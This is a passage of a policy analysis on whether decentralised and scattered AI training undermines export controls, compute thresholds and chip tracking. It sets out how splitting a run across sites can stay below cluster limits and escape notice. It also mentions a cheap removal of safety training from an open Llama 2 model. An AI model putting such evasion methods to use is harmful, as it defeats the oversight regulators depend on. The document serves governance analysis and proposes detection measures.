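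DeepSeek's experience supports them. Its engineers overcame the slow links but couldn't get more chips. According to Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek's network design could have connected up to 16,384 GPUs, but the company installed only slightly more than 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". At their figure of about 250 billion FLOP per token, pretraining DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 1/270 of Astra's total.

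Pooling its largest sites would now save China a few months on a model of Astra's size, but it could eventually build one at a single site. Huawei's Horinger site, which Epoch AI put at about 105,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026, could match Astra's training compute alone in about six months if its chips ran as efficiently as those in frontier data centres. Three such sites working together could do it in about 11 weeks.

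A next-generation run would be harder. One five times the size of Astra, finished in 100 days, would need nine Horingers if they worked together perfectly, and about 16 with the estimated penalty for pooling. At that scale, the shortage of chips is a much bigger obstacle than the distance between them.

Kryś and colleagues also suggest that export controls could focus more on the network inside each server and on the bandwidth and latency of GPU memory. The case for controlling memory bandwidth is strong, since no technique covered here can replace it, and BIS has already moved in that direction. The case for controlling server links is weaker because, although scattered training still needs them, the H800 showed that a good engineering team can manage with less than half the usual bandwidth. Limiting both links and processing speed might be useful, but the 2022 rule allowed chips that met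 either limit.

Licensing decisions could easily outweigh any of these technical gains. An H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, so if BIS approved the sale of 105,000 H200s to China, the country would gain about as much computing power as Horinger has today.

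## Do compute thresholds still catch models trained this way?

Legal compute thresholds apply either to models or to clusters. A model threshold counts all the FLOP that went into a model, wherever the chips were. A cluster threshold is based on the combined speed of connected chips in one place. Spreading a training run over many sites doesn't lower the model's total, so the developer has the same duties under a model threshold. But it can leave every site below the cluster threshold, so that none of the clusters has to be reported.

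The table lists the main examples of compute thresholds. Two come from a treaty that Scher and co-authors proposed in 2025, which would ban the largest training runs worldwide and make owners register even small clusters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes that proposal and the limits in Executive Order 14110.

| Rule | Limit | Status | Does scattering a run avoid it? |
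|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models | 10^25 FLOP | In force | No |
| California SB 53, models | 10^26 operations | In force | No |
| New York RAISE Act, models | 10^26 operations | Takes effect January 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315, models | 10^26 operations | Enacted 2026 | No |
| Executive Order 14110, models | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked | No |
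| Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10^20 operations per second, with fast networking | Revoked | Yes, if each site is below the limit |
| Treaty proposal, models | 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, 10^23 for fine-tuning | Proposal only | No |
| Treaty proposal, clusters | 16 H100-equivalents | Proposal only | Yes, if each site is below the limit |

### How the EU counts a scattered run

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, but they explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act and will enforce it. One of their rules for counting training compute fits low-communication training almost exactly. If a developer makes a model by averaging or merging several sets of weights, as DiLoCo does, the compute used to train all of them counts. Ten sites that each do 2 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore produce a model with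 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold, although no single site comes near it.

The Commission accepts two ways of estimating the total. A developer can use the six-FLOP rule or count hardware:

training compute = number of GPUs × time × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

For a training run spread across several sites, the developer would do this for each site and add up the results. An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. The estimate can be off by up to 30 percent.

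Memory offloading doesn't change the compute counted toward legal thresholds either. MegaTrain's recomputation raises training compute from 6 to about 8 FLOP per parameter per token, but the guidelines let developers exclude recomputation that only saves memory.

Spreading training across many sites can push a model over the threshold, because the law counts all the compute used, including what is wasted. Epoch AI's estimate implies that a run with 50 replicas needs about 2.1 times as much compute to reach the same quality. A model that takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP in one data centre would take slightly more than 10^25 across 50 sites, and its developer would face the stricter duties.

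The rules are less clear about work that never reaches the model. Counting the updates that Covenant-72B's validator left unused would raise that model's compute total by about 44 percent, which is more than the permitted error. The Commission's general rule is to count compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and unused updates contributed nothing. But the guidelines also count the compute used to generate synthetic training examples that the developer threw away, because the developer had to generate them all to find the good ones. A regulator could make the same argument about unused updates.

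Covenant-72B is far below 10^25 FLOP on either count, but it is above 10^23, the Commission's rough test for whether a language model is "general-purpose". Anyone who supplies such a model commercially in the EU must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, even if the model is open source. These lighter duties therefore already apply at the scale of the largest training runs over the internet, though INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B fall below 10^23 FLOP.

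Notifying the Commission on time is harder for an open run. A provider has to do so within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or of learning that the model will cross it. The AI Act assumes that developers can tell early whether it will, because they allocate compute before they start. A project whose contributors come and go can't be sure how much compute it will end up with, so it would have to keep a running count of what it has used.

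### The American state laws

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) and the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) define frontier models and developers in nearly identical terms. The New York and Illinois texts are bills, not the final acts. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much compute. These definitions don't depend on where the chips are or how they are connected.

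Spreading a training run across sites might widen a law's reach, because jurisdiction depends on location. The New York bill covers models developed "in whole or in part" in the state, so a run with one site in Buffalo could qualify. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives a narrower reading, in which the law applies to developers who make their models available in New York.

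The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting their affiliates. In Illinois these companies must also hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York originally defined large developers by compute, but an amendment replaced this with the revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

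Splitting up a training run doesn't change a company's revenue, and governments can check revenue much more easily than FLOP. But the revenue test misses a developer with plenty of money and little revenue. At $4 an hour and 600 TFLOPS per H100-equivalent, 10^26 FLOP costs about $185 million at one site and about $390 million spread over 50 sites. A well-funded startup could pay that before it earned anything. It would still have to publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents, but the civil penalties in the New York bill apply only to large developers.

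### Fine-tuned models

Memory offloading does expose a gap in the rules, because it makes it practical to fine-tune a large model on one machine. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifications above the one-third threshold as exceptional.

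Training Llama 3 70B took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold for that model would be one third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 1/5,000 of the threshold. A single GH200 sustaining 250 TFLOPS would need 266 years to reach the threshold.

Removing a model's safeguards probably takes even less compute. It could well cause a significant change in systemic risk, which is the Commission's underlying criterion, but the compute test wouldn't flag it. The Commission calls the test "indicative", so it has some room to judge such cases individually.

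The state laws leave the same gap. Someone who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it for a week hasn't used 10^26 operations and, on the most natural reading, isn't a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine also reads the New York law as excluding companies that only use, deploy, license or host other developers' models.

### Cluster thresholds and compute structuring

A cluster threshold is useful if a cluster below it can't train a worrying model in a reasonable time. By that standard, the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110 was loose. A cluster just under 10^20 operations per second, running at 30 percent of its rated speed, could do 10^26 FLOP by itself in about 39 days. But the order's model threshold would have covered that run. The order also set a networking threshold of 100 gigabits per second, though Rahman gives 300 for both the order and the reporting rule that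 BIS proposed under it. Neither the order nor the proposed rule is in effect.

Counting 8-bit operations, the executive order's limit is about 50,000 H100s, while Scher and co-authors set theirs at 16. Sixteen H100s at 600 TFLOPS each would take more than three years to do the 10^24 FLOP at which their treaty would ban a run, so the limit would work well if every small cluster had to train alone. But small clusters can train together, as INTELLECT-1's groups did. Although each group had only eight H100s, half the number that would require registration, the whole run took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is within the range the treaty would monitor.

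The treaty's low limit was meant to make this kind of pooling difficult. Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a developer could still cross the thresholds using only unregistered clusters, at a hardware cost that rises from about $2 million at 10^24 FLOP to billions at 10^26. The estimate extrapolates far beyond what anyone has tested, from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many replicas. Rahman is confident that scattered runs can cross the thresholds but much less sure of the numbers above 10^26. By the same estimate, the most expensive of these models would be about as good as a conventional one trained with a fifth as much compute.

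Researchers call splitting a training run to stay under a limit "compute structuring". Kryś and colleagues describe an actor who divides one run into parallel workloads at several cloud providers. Ansari compares this with financial structuring. American banks have to report large cash transactions as a check on money laundering, and a customer who splits a deposit to avoid the report commits an offence even if the money is clean.

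A limit on cluster size alone doesn't prohibit splitting a training run across sites, so a company can train one model on ten small sites and still comply. A threshold on the model's total training compute still applies, because splitting the work doesn't reduce the total, and a developer who crosses it without filing breaks the law. Regulators can also write cluster limits that add sites together. According to Morrison Foerster, the BIS limit on data centres that serve Chinese-headquartered companies counts linked data centres together.

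### Knowing that a run took place

The bigger problem is that officials may never learn about the run. Model thresholds rely on developers to report their own compute. When frontier training needed a single site drawing 100 megawatts or more, a government could notice the site even if the developer didn't report the run. A run spread over 50 sites of about 9 megawatts each is much harder to notice, although the developer's legal duties are the same.

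Releasing the model restores some of that knowledge. If a model performs like the most advanced ones, the Commission can designate it as a systemic-risk model even without being notified. The Commission can also demand information and, since August 2026, fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A secret training run is therefore likely to stay secret only if the developer keeps the model private.

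Private use doesn't always remove the legal duties. The Commission treats a model as on the market if its developer uses it internally for something essential to a product or service, or in a way that affects people's rights in the EU. Large developers in California and New York must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But these duties still rely on developers to report themselves.

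California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered.

### Are thresholds failing?

In late 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball published *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* in Hyperdimensional. He accepts compute thresholds as a first draft, good enough for getting the leading AI companies to talk to the government, but doubts that they can last. Most of his reasons don't involve decentralized training. Compute gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more and more companies. Developers also learn to train capable models with less compute. Ball points to 8-billion-parameter models that matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks 18 months after its release. And reasoning models get better when they have more computing time to answer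 a question, which a training total doesn't include.

Ball also raises decentralised training, using the example of a rule that makes data centres check the identity of customers who use more than a certain amount of compute. Customers could avoid the check by splitting a run across facilities so that each piece stays under the limit. This is a good objection to per-facility limits, which have the same weakness as cluster thresholds. A threshold for the whole model would still apply, though violations would be harder to discover. Ball didn't expect the leading AI companies to hide their runs this way, and he thought training on millions of personal devices was unlikely.

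Transformer reports that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think these fears are overstated because so few companies own enough chips. A government can track those companies' chip purchases whether the chips go to one site or twenty. Cloud providers could also share their records to expose a customer who splits a job among them.

The article does describe a risk from reinforcement learning, which needs less communication. The legal thresholds cover this compute, since the three state laws name reinforcement learning explicitly and the EU counts compute used to generate non-public training data. But in INTELLECT-2, contributors' machines did about four times as much computing as the machines that trained the model, so the organiser's own servers would have recorded only about a fifth of the total.

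Evidence since then supports both sides. In 2024 Ball wrote that nobody knew whether a training run could span data centres with different owners or mix types of hardware. Covenant-72B has since been trained across data centres with different owners, and Google's Decoupled DiLoCo experiments have mixed two generations of chips. But Heim and Pilz's point about scale still holds, because Covenant-72B took about 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP.

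Mueller, whom Ansari treats as the strongest sceptic, goes further than Ball. He argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure. That might be true of a rule meant to catch every training run, but the 10^26 thresholds are aimed at the few developers who can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one. Ansari takes Mueller's argument more seriously, and warns that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade if scattered training keeps scaling.

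For now, falling costs are probably a bigger problem for model thresholds than scattered training. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it hadn't committed to doing so. Rahman cites an Epoch AI figure that the computing speed a dollar buys grows 1.37-fold a year. If rental prices fell at the same rate, the $185 million cost of 10^26 FLOP would drop below $40 million in five years. Regulators can respond by raising the threshold, as the AI Act allows the Commission to do, but that won't help them find a hidden run.

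### Who is responsible for a model with hundreds of contributors?

Open training runs are easy to find because they have to advertise for contributors, and anyone can work out the total compute if the organisers publish the model's size and token count. But it may be unclear who has to comply with the law.

So far, every model trained this way has had an organiser. Prime Intellect ran INTELLECT-1, Pluralis Research ran Pluralis-8B, and Lidin and colleagues designed the training of Covenant-72B, even though contributors could join without approval.

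The Commission's guidelines would probably cover the organisers in all three cases. If a consortium has various people or organisations develop a model for it and then puts the model on the market, the coordinator is usually the provider. Sometimes the provider is the consortium itself, and the Commission would decide case by case. A website that only hosts the model file isn't the provider.

The New York and Illinois bills are broader. They define "person" to include joint ventures, associations and any "group of persons acting in concert", which could cover several hundred volunteers who knowingly train one model together. (California's list of definitions doesn't include "person".) A volunteer who supplied a hundredth of the compute would be far below 10^26 operations alone, so the duty would fall on the group. The bills don't specify which member would have to file the reports. It is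 also unclear how the revenue test would work. The test counts affiliates, meaning companies under common control, and volunteers don't control one another. The group's revenue might be zero or the sum of its members' earnings.

The omission of governments is more important. The definition covers only individuals, businesses and other nongovernmental groups, so a state that trained a frontier model across its own data centres wouldn't be a frontier developer under either bill.

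Some duties would be hard for an open project to meet even with a willing organiser. Providers of systemic-risk models in the EU must protect the model with adequate cybersecurity, and large developers in New York must explain how they keep unreleased weights from being stolen. In a run like Covenant-72B, anyone with the hardware can get a complete copy of the weights during training. To comply, an open run above 10^25 FLOP would probably have to split the model so that no contributor held all of it, as Pluralis did.

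A network with no organiser would be the hardest case. Kryś and colleagues warn that it might have no obvious point of accountability and no one who could shut it down. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly rules out distribution in the EU, a company that later builds the model into a product there becomes its provider. The guidelines don't discuss models with no identifiable developer, but the same approach would make the first company to sell such a model in the EU responsible for it. It wouldn't cover people who download the weights and run the model themselves.

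## Which countermeasures work against scattered training?

Regulators need ways to find and stop scattered training runs. Rahman rated six countermeasures by how well each would work if governments adopted it. The ratings are judgements, not test results.

| Countermeasure | Against non-state actors | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
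| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower rewards | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

Bandwidth caps low enough to hinder a scattered run would hinder everyone else too. Rahman estimates that the hardware for the cheapest scattered run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $31 million with links of 100 megabits per second, $119 million with 30 and $2.8 billion with 10. The average American connection downloads at 310 megabits per second. Traffic monitoring would be less effective than caps because encryption hides what the data is, leaving only its volume and route visible. Each site in such a run needs less than 40 megabits per second, less than the average American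 connection can upload.

### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip, and owners would have to report every chip they buy, transfer or retire. Scattering a run wastes compute, so it takes more chips than a run in one data centre, and a registry would cover those chips wherever they are. The 50-site run that would match GPT-6 Astra needs an estimated 413,000 H100-equivalents, and an owner with that many chips would stand out in the registry.

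Smaller runs are much harder to pick out. Rahman's cheapest configuration for a 10^25 FLOP run uses 544 Nvidia GH200s, with 16 at each of 34 sites. By comparison, the world had 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

Owners may also report falsely, so researchers want to pair a registry with a way to check where chips are. The leading proposal times a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal can beat light, which travels 300 km in a millisecond, so:

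distance to the chip ≤ 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply within 2 milliseconds shows that the chip is less than 300 km away. Slow equipment on the route can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. As long as the key stays secret, this location check is much harder to fake than a GPS position, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). IAPS also expects that a software-only version would be feasible soon and fairly cheap.

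Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five ways to check on chips: in-person inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software and remote location. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only physical inspections and timed signals are currently verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals.

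These location checks are meant to catch smuggling, which is an easier problem than scattered training. CSET estimates that they are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell whether 64 chips in one city are in one building or four, which a rule about cluster size depends on.

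Inspectors also learn little about a chip's use from its location. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A correctly located chip can still be part of an unreported run, so Rahman's claim that location checks on enough chips would rule out scattered training altogether seems too strong. The checks would show inspectors roughly where chips are, and a large group of chips that stopped responding would be a good reason to investigate.

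### Chips already sold

The hardware-enabled mechanisms that Rahman considers don't exist on current chips. Owners can add them later only to chips that already have suitable firmware, which many lack, so even a perfect design would miss much of the hardware now in use.

World AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, so if every new chip carried a location check from today, about 70 percent of capacity would have one after a year and 91 percent after two. But old chips keep working, and one run can probably mix them with new ones. The stock of chips at the end of 2025 was 38 times what the 50-site run would need.

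Some of the untracked chips are already in places where American rules prohibit them. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Chips from Chinese makers such as Huawei would also be outside any American tracking rule.

### What Nvidia and Congress have done

Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026 that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and judges their location from server data and signal delay. Those GPUs are probably less than 1 percent of the world's AI chips. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News. Because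 the cloud company installs the software, Fleet Intelligence is a weaker safeguard than a function built into the chip that its owner can't remove.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced chips sent abroad. It isn't law yet, but on December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that the text could come out within days.

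The Chip Security Act may not lead to location checks on chips. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits would meet the requirement. If the act passes this month in that form, the requirement could come as late as December 2027.

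The main dispute over chip tracking is no longer whether it is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this.

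### Licences and limits on fast links

Offline licensing goes further than tracking, because a chip would work only while it held a valid licence, which an authority would renew at intervals. Rahman credits the idea to a 2024 paper by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. Licensing doesn't depend on a chip's location or connection speed, so scattering a run wouldn't weaken it. If the authority stopped renewing the licences, the run would end when the last ones expired.

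The authority would still need to know which chips belong together. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take one H100 about 193,000 days, at the 600 TFLOPS that Epoch AI assumes for frontier data centres. If that work were spread over many owners and a year of licence renewals, it might look like ordinary business. So licensing needs a registry as well as chips that resist tampering. Licensing also gives the authority the power to switch off other people's data centres, which foreign buyers and governments would probably resist.

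A related proposal, called "fixed set", would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with an approved group of other chips. As Rahman describes it, the mechanism restricts high-bandwidth links, which DiLoCo was designed to do without, although Rahman also writes that it would directly block the communication DiLoCo depends on. Rahman's paper models runs over connections of 100 megabits per second, whereas modern data centres use 400 gigabits per second or more. A limit of 100 gigabits per second, the figure in Executive Order 14110, would be 2,500 times the 40 megabits per second that one of Rahman's sites needs.

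To stop the exchange, a government would have to restrict ordinary internet traffic to and from the servers, which has the same problems as bandwidth caps. Fixed set could still be useful because it would prevent anyone from building a large cluster outside the approved groups. A developer would then have to scatter the run, which Rahman estimates would cost about three times as much as using a single cluster for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

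### A memory limit for unregistered clusters

Every cluster threshold enacted or proposed so far has measured computing speed, not memory. Older chips often have a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty A100s are slightly slower than 16 H100s, the limit in the treaty proposal by Scher and co-authors, but they have 4,000 GB of high-bandwidth memory, while the H100s have 1,280 GB. Rahman therefore proposes also requiring owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB.

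Rahman estimates that with less memory, the largest model an unregistered site could train would shrink from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A developer would then have to overtrain a small model, which wastes compute, or split a larger one between sites and compress the activations to fit through slow links. Getting an equally good model would take about five times as many sites, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly 50 percent more.

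The memory limit would mostly affect chips with a lot of memory for their speed. An owner could have only nine H200s without registering, instead of 16. The limit would add nothing for Rubin, because four Rubin GPUs already exceed the speed limit and have only 1,152 GB in total. Rahman says the rule would spare research workstations and standard eight-GPU servers. However, one passage puts the threshold at 4,000 GB, which contradicts the rest of the proposal.

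Memory offloading weakens the case for this limit. Rahman's figures come to about 14 bytes of HBM per parameter, so they are based on keeping the whole training state on the GPUs. Systems such as MegaTrain keep it in host memory, which doesn't count toward the proposed limit. At 12 bytes per parameter, even the 240-billion-parameter model would need only 2.9 TB, which fits in a large server.

Offloading slows each chip. MegaTrain sustained about 250 TFLOPS on a GH200, well under half of what Epoch AI assumes for an H100-equivalent in a frontier data centre, so a developer would probably need more than twice as many chips to match that speed. Nobody has published a test of offloading combined with low-communication training at this scale. A regulator could count host memory in servers that contain AI chips, but the limit would then cover many machines that companies use for other work.

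### Split workloads at cloud providers

A developer who rents chips leaves records with the cloud provider. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to use those records to recognise one training run divided into several jobs. Their method depends on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
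2. Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and energy use without looking at the customer's code or data.
3. Providers verify who their customers are.
4. Providers share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator.
5. Developers want a frontier model within about 18 months. A method that forces them to take three years or more has succeeded.

The method first checks each job separately, comparing its total compute, its speed and the bandwidth between its servers with three thresholds. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as possible training. The compute threshold for a single job is far below the legal one, for example 10^24 operations when the legal threshold is 10^26, so that pieces of a larger run don't go unnoticed.

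The second step adds up each customer's suspicious jobs, both those that follow one another and those that run at the same time and exchange data. If the total passes the legal limit, or the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model in less than about three years, an inspector examines them. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, that speed is about 10^18 FLOP per second, or roughly 1,800 H100s in practice. Customers can't get under the thresholds by adding unrelated activity to a job, because that only raises the totals.

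Seferis and Fist think low-communication training would still be detectable. A normal training job exchanges no data with the outside world, so even a thousandth of the usual synchronisation traffic should stand out. Whether it is caught depends on the threshold for data exchange, which they would set a few orders of magnitude below the traffic of standard training. Standard training of a model the size of Covenant-72B would send about 54,000 TB over the run, while each Covenant-72B peer uploaded about 12 TB. A threshold 1,000 times below standard training (about 54 TB) would miss that upload, but one 10,000 times below (about 5.4 TB) would catch it.

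They concede one failure case, in which the parts of a model train almost independently and exchange almost no data. For example, the experts of a mixture-of-experts model could be trained separately and combined at the end, though this has been tried only at small scale. Their other reason for confidence, that the largest tests used four servers and models of up to a billion parameters, is out of date because the Covenant-72B project has since trained a model more than 70 times that size.

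The fourth assumption is the weakest today, because providers only partly share this information. Without full sharing, a customer who uses three providers can look like three smaller customers. Heim and Egan suggested a cryptographic technique called private set intersection, which would let providers learn only that a customer near the limit is also a heavy user elsewhere. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on customer checks and monitoring was moving too slowly.

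The first assumption doesn't hold for smaller runs. Only a few providers can host a run like Astra's, but many could host part of a run of 10^25 FLOP. Cloud monitoring also misses developers who own their chips. It would miss a run by many volunteers with separate accounts too, because no single account would use much of the total compute, but such open runs are easy to find without it.

None of these countermeasures helps with fine-tuning on one machine. Seferis and Fist list the removal of safeguards from open models as another failure case, and cite a 2023 paper by Gade and colleagues, who cheaply removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Seferis and Fist would prefer developers to build models whose safeguards cost about as much to remove as the models cost to train, but it isn't clear whether anyone can do this for a frontier model.

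### Whistleblowers and inspections

A scattered run needs people to buy, install and repair hardware at every site, and any of them might report it. Rahman proposes a reward scheme modeled on the one run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. A scheme for training runs would need no new chips, so it could start at once and cover hardware sold years ago.

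More sites mean more chances of a report. If each site independently has a chance p of being exposed:

chance that at least one site is exposed = 1 − (1 − p)^sites

Suppose each site independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing the run, a figure chosen only for illustration. A run with 34 sites then has a 29 percent chance of exposure, and a run with 170 has an 82 percent chance. This higher chance of exposure is the best argument for the memory limit, if the limit does multiply the number of sites by five. The 50 percent cost increase would not deter a rich developer.

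The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would offer such rewards for reports of chip export violations, but not of unauthorised training. Rahman wrote in May that the Senate had passed it. It isn't among the three bills that Scott agreed to attach to the defence bill, so it will probably have to become law another way. Rewards also do little against a state that trains models on its own territory, where informants have more to fear and American law can't protect them.

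Inspectors can follow up a tip. Rahman recommends challenge inspections, which take place at short notice, and points to the nuclear inspections that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's sites, 18 a year from 2011 to 2022. Short notice is essential because chips are easy to move. Rehman, who has no legal training, reasonably objects that the Chip Security Act calls only for "periodic" audits, which a site could anticipate.

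Searching one site can expose the rest of a network, because the machines at each site have to exchange updates with the others. But software like Decoupled DiLoCo keeps training when some machines disappear, so Rahman advises inspecting the suspected sites at the same time. Financial records can help inspectors find these sites. Rahman estimates that matching the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B would take about $441 million of hardware under the treaty's limits, a purchase that would be hard to miss in a market economy. Hardware for a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost much less and probably not attract attention.

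### Stopping a run and recalling the model

When one company runs the training, a government can order the company to stop or its cloud providers to cut it off. Open runs so far have had similar points of control, such as Covenant-72B's validator and the Pluralis server that admitted contributors. A fully peer-to-peer run would have none, and its participants could be in dozens of countries. Kryś and colleagues report that developers of decentralised AI acknowledge this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution.

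Recalling a model is harder than stopping its training. In a run like Covenant-72B, peers hold full copies of the model, and an order to stop training would not remove them. Once a developer has published the weights, no one can recall every copy.

Governments can still limit how widely people use a published model. Kryś and colleagues point out that serving a large model to many users takes specialised chips, mostly in data centres, where a regulator can act. This wouldn't stop a single user from running a large model slowly on one server. It would also stop working if volunteers learned to run large models together over the internet as well as train them.

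A 2024 position paper, *Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, argues that splitting models across machines with many independent owners would reduce the risk from frontier models and bring new forms of governance. One plausible advantage is that no single company could decide how to use such a model, and it would run only while enough owners kept their machines connected. Owners who came to see the model as dangerous could disconnect. But a government would have to persuade them to do so, and owners who earned money from the model would have a reason to stay connected.

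Kryś and colleagues see other benefits in decentralisation, such as less concentrated power and training on private data that never leaves its owner, but they don't take a side on whether it is good overall. They suggest asking how much risk it adds to what already exists, and think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve. Covenant-72B meets the first condition, because it is about as good as a large open model from 2023.
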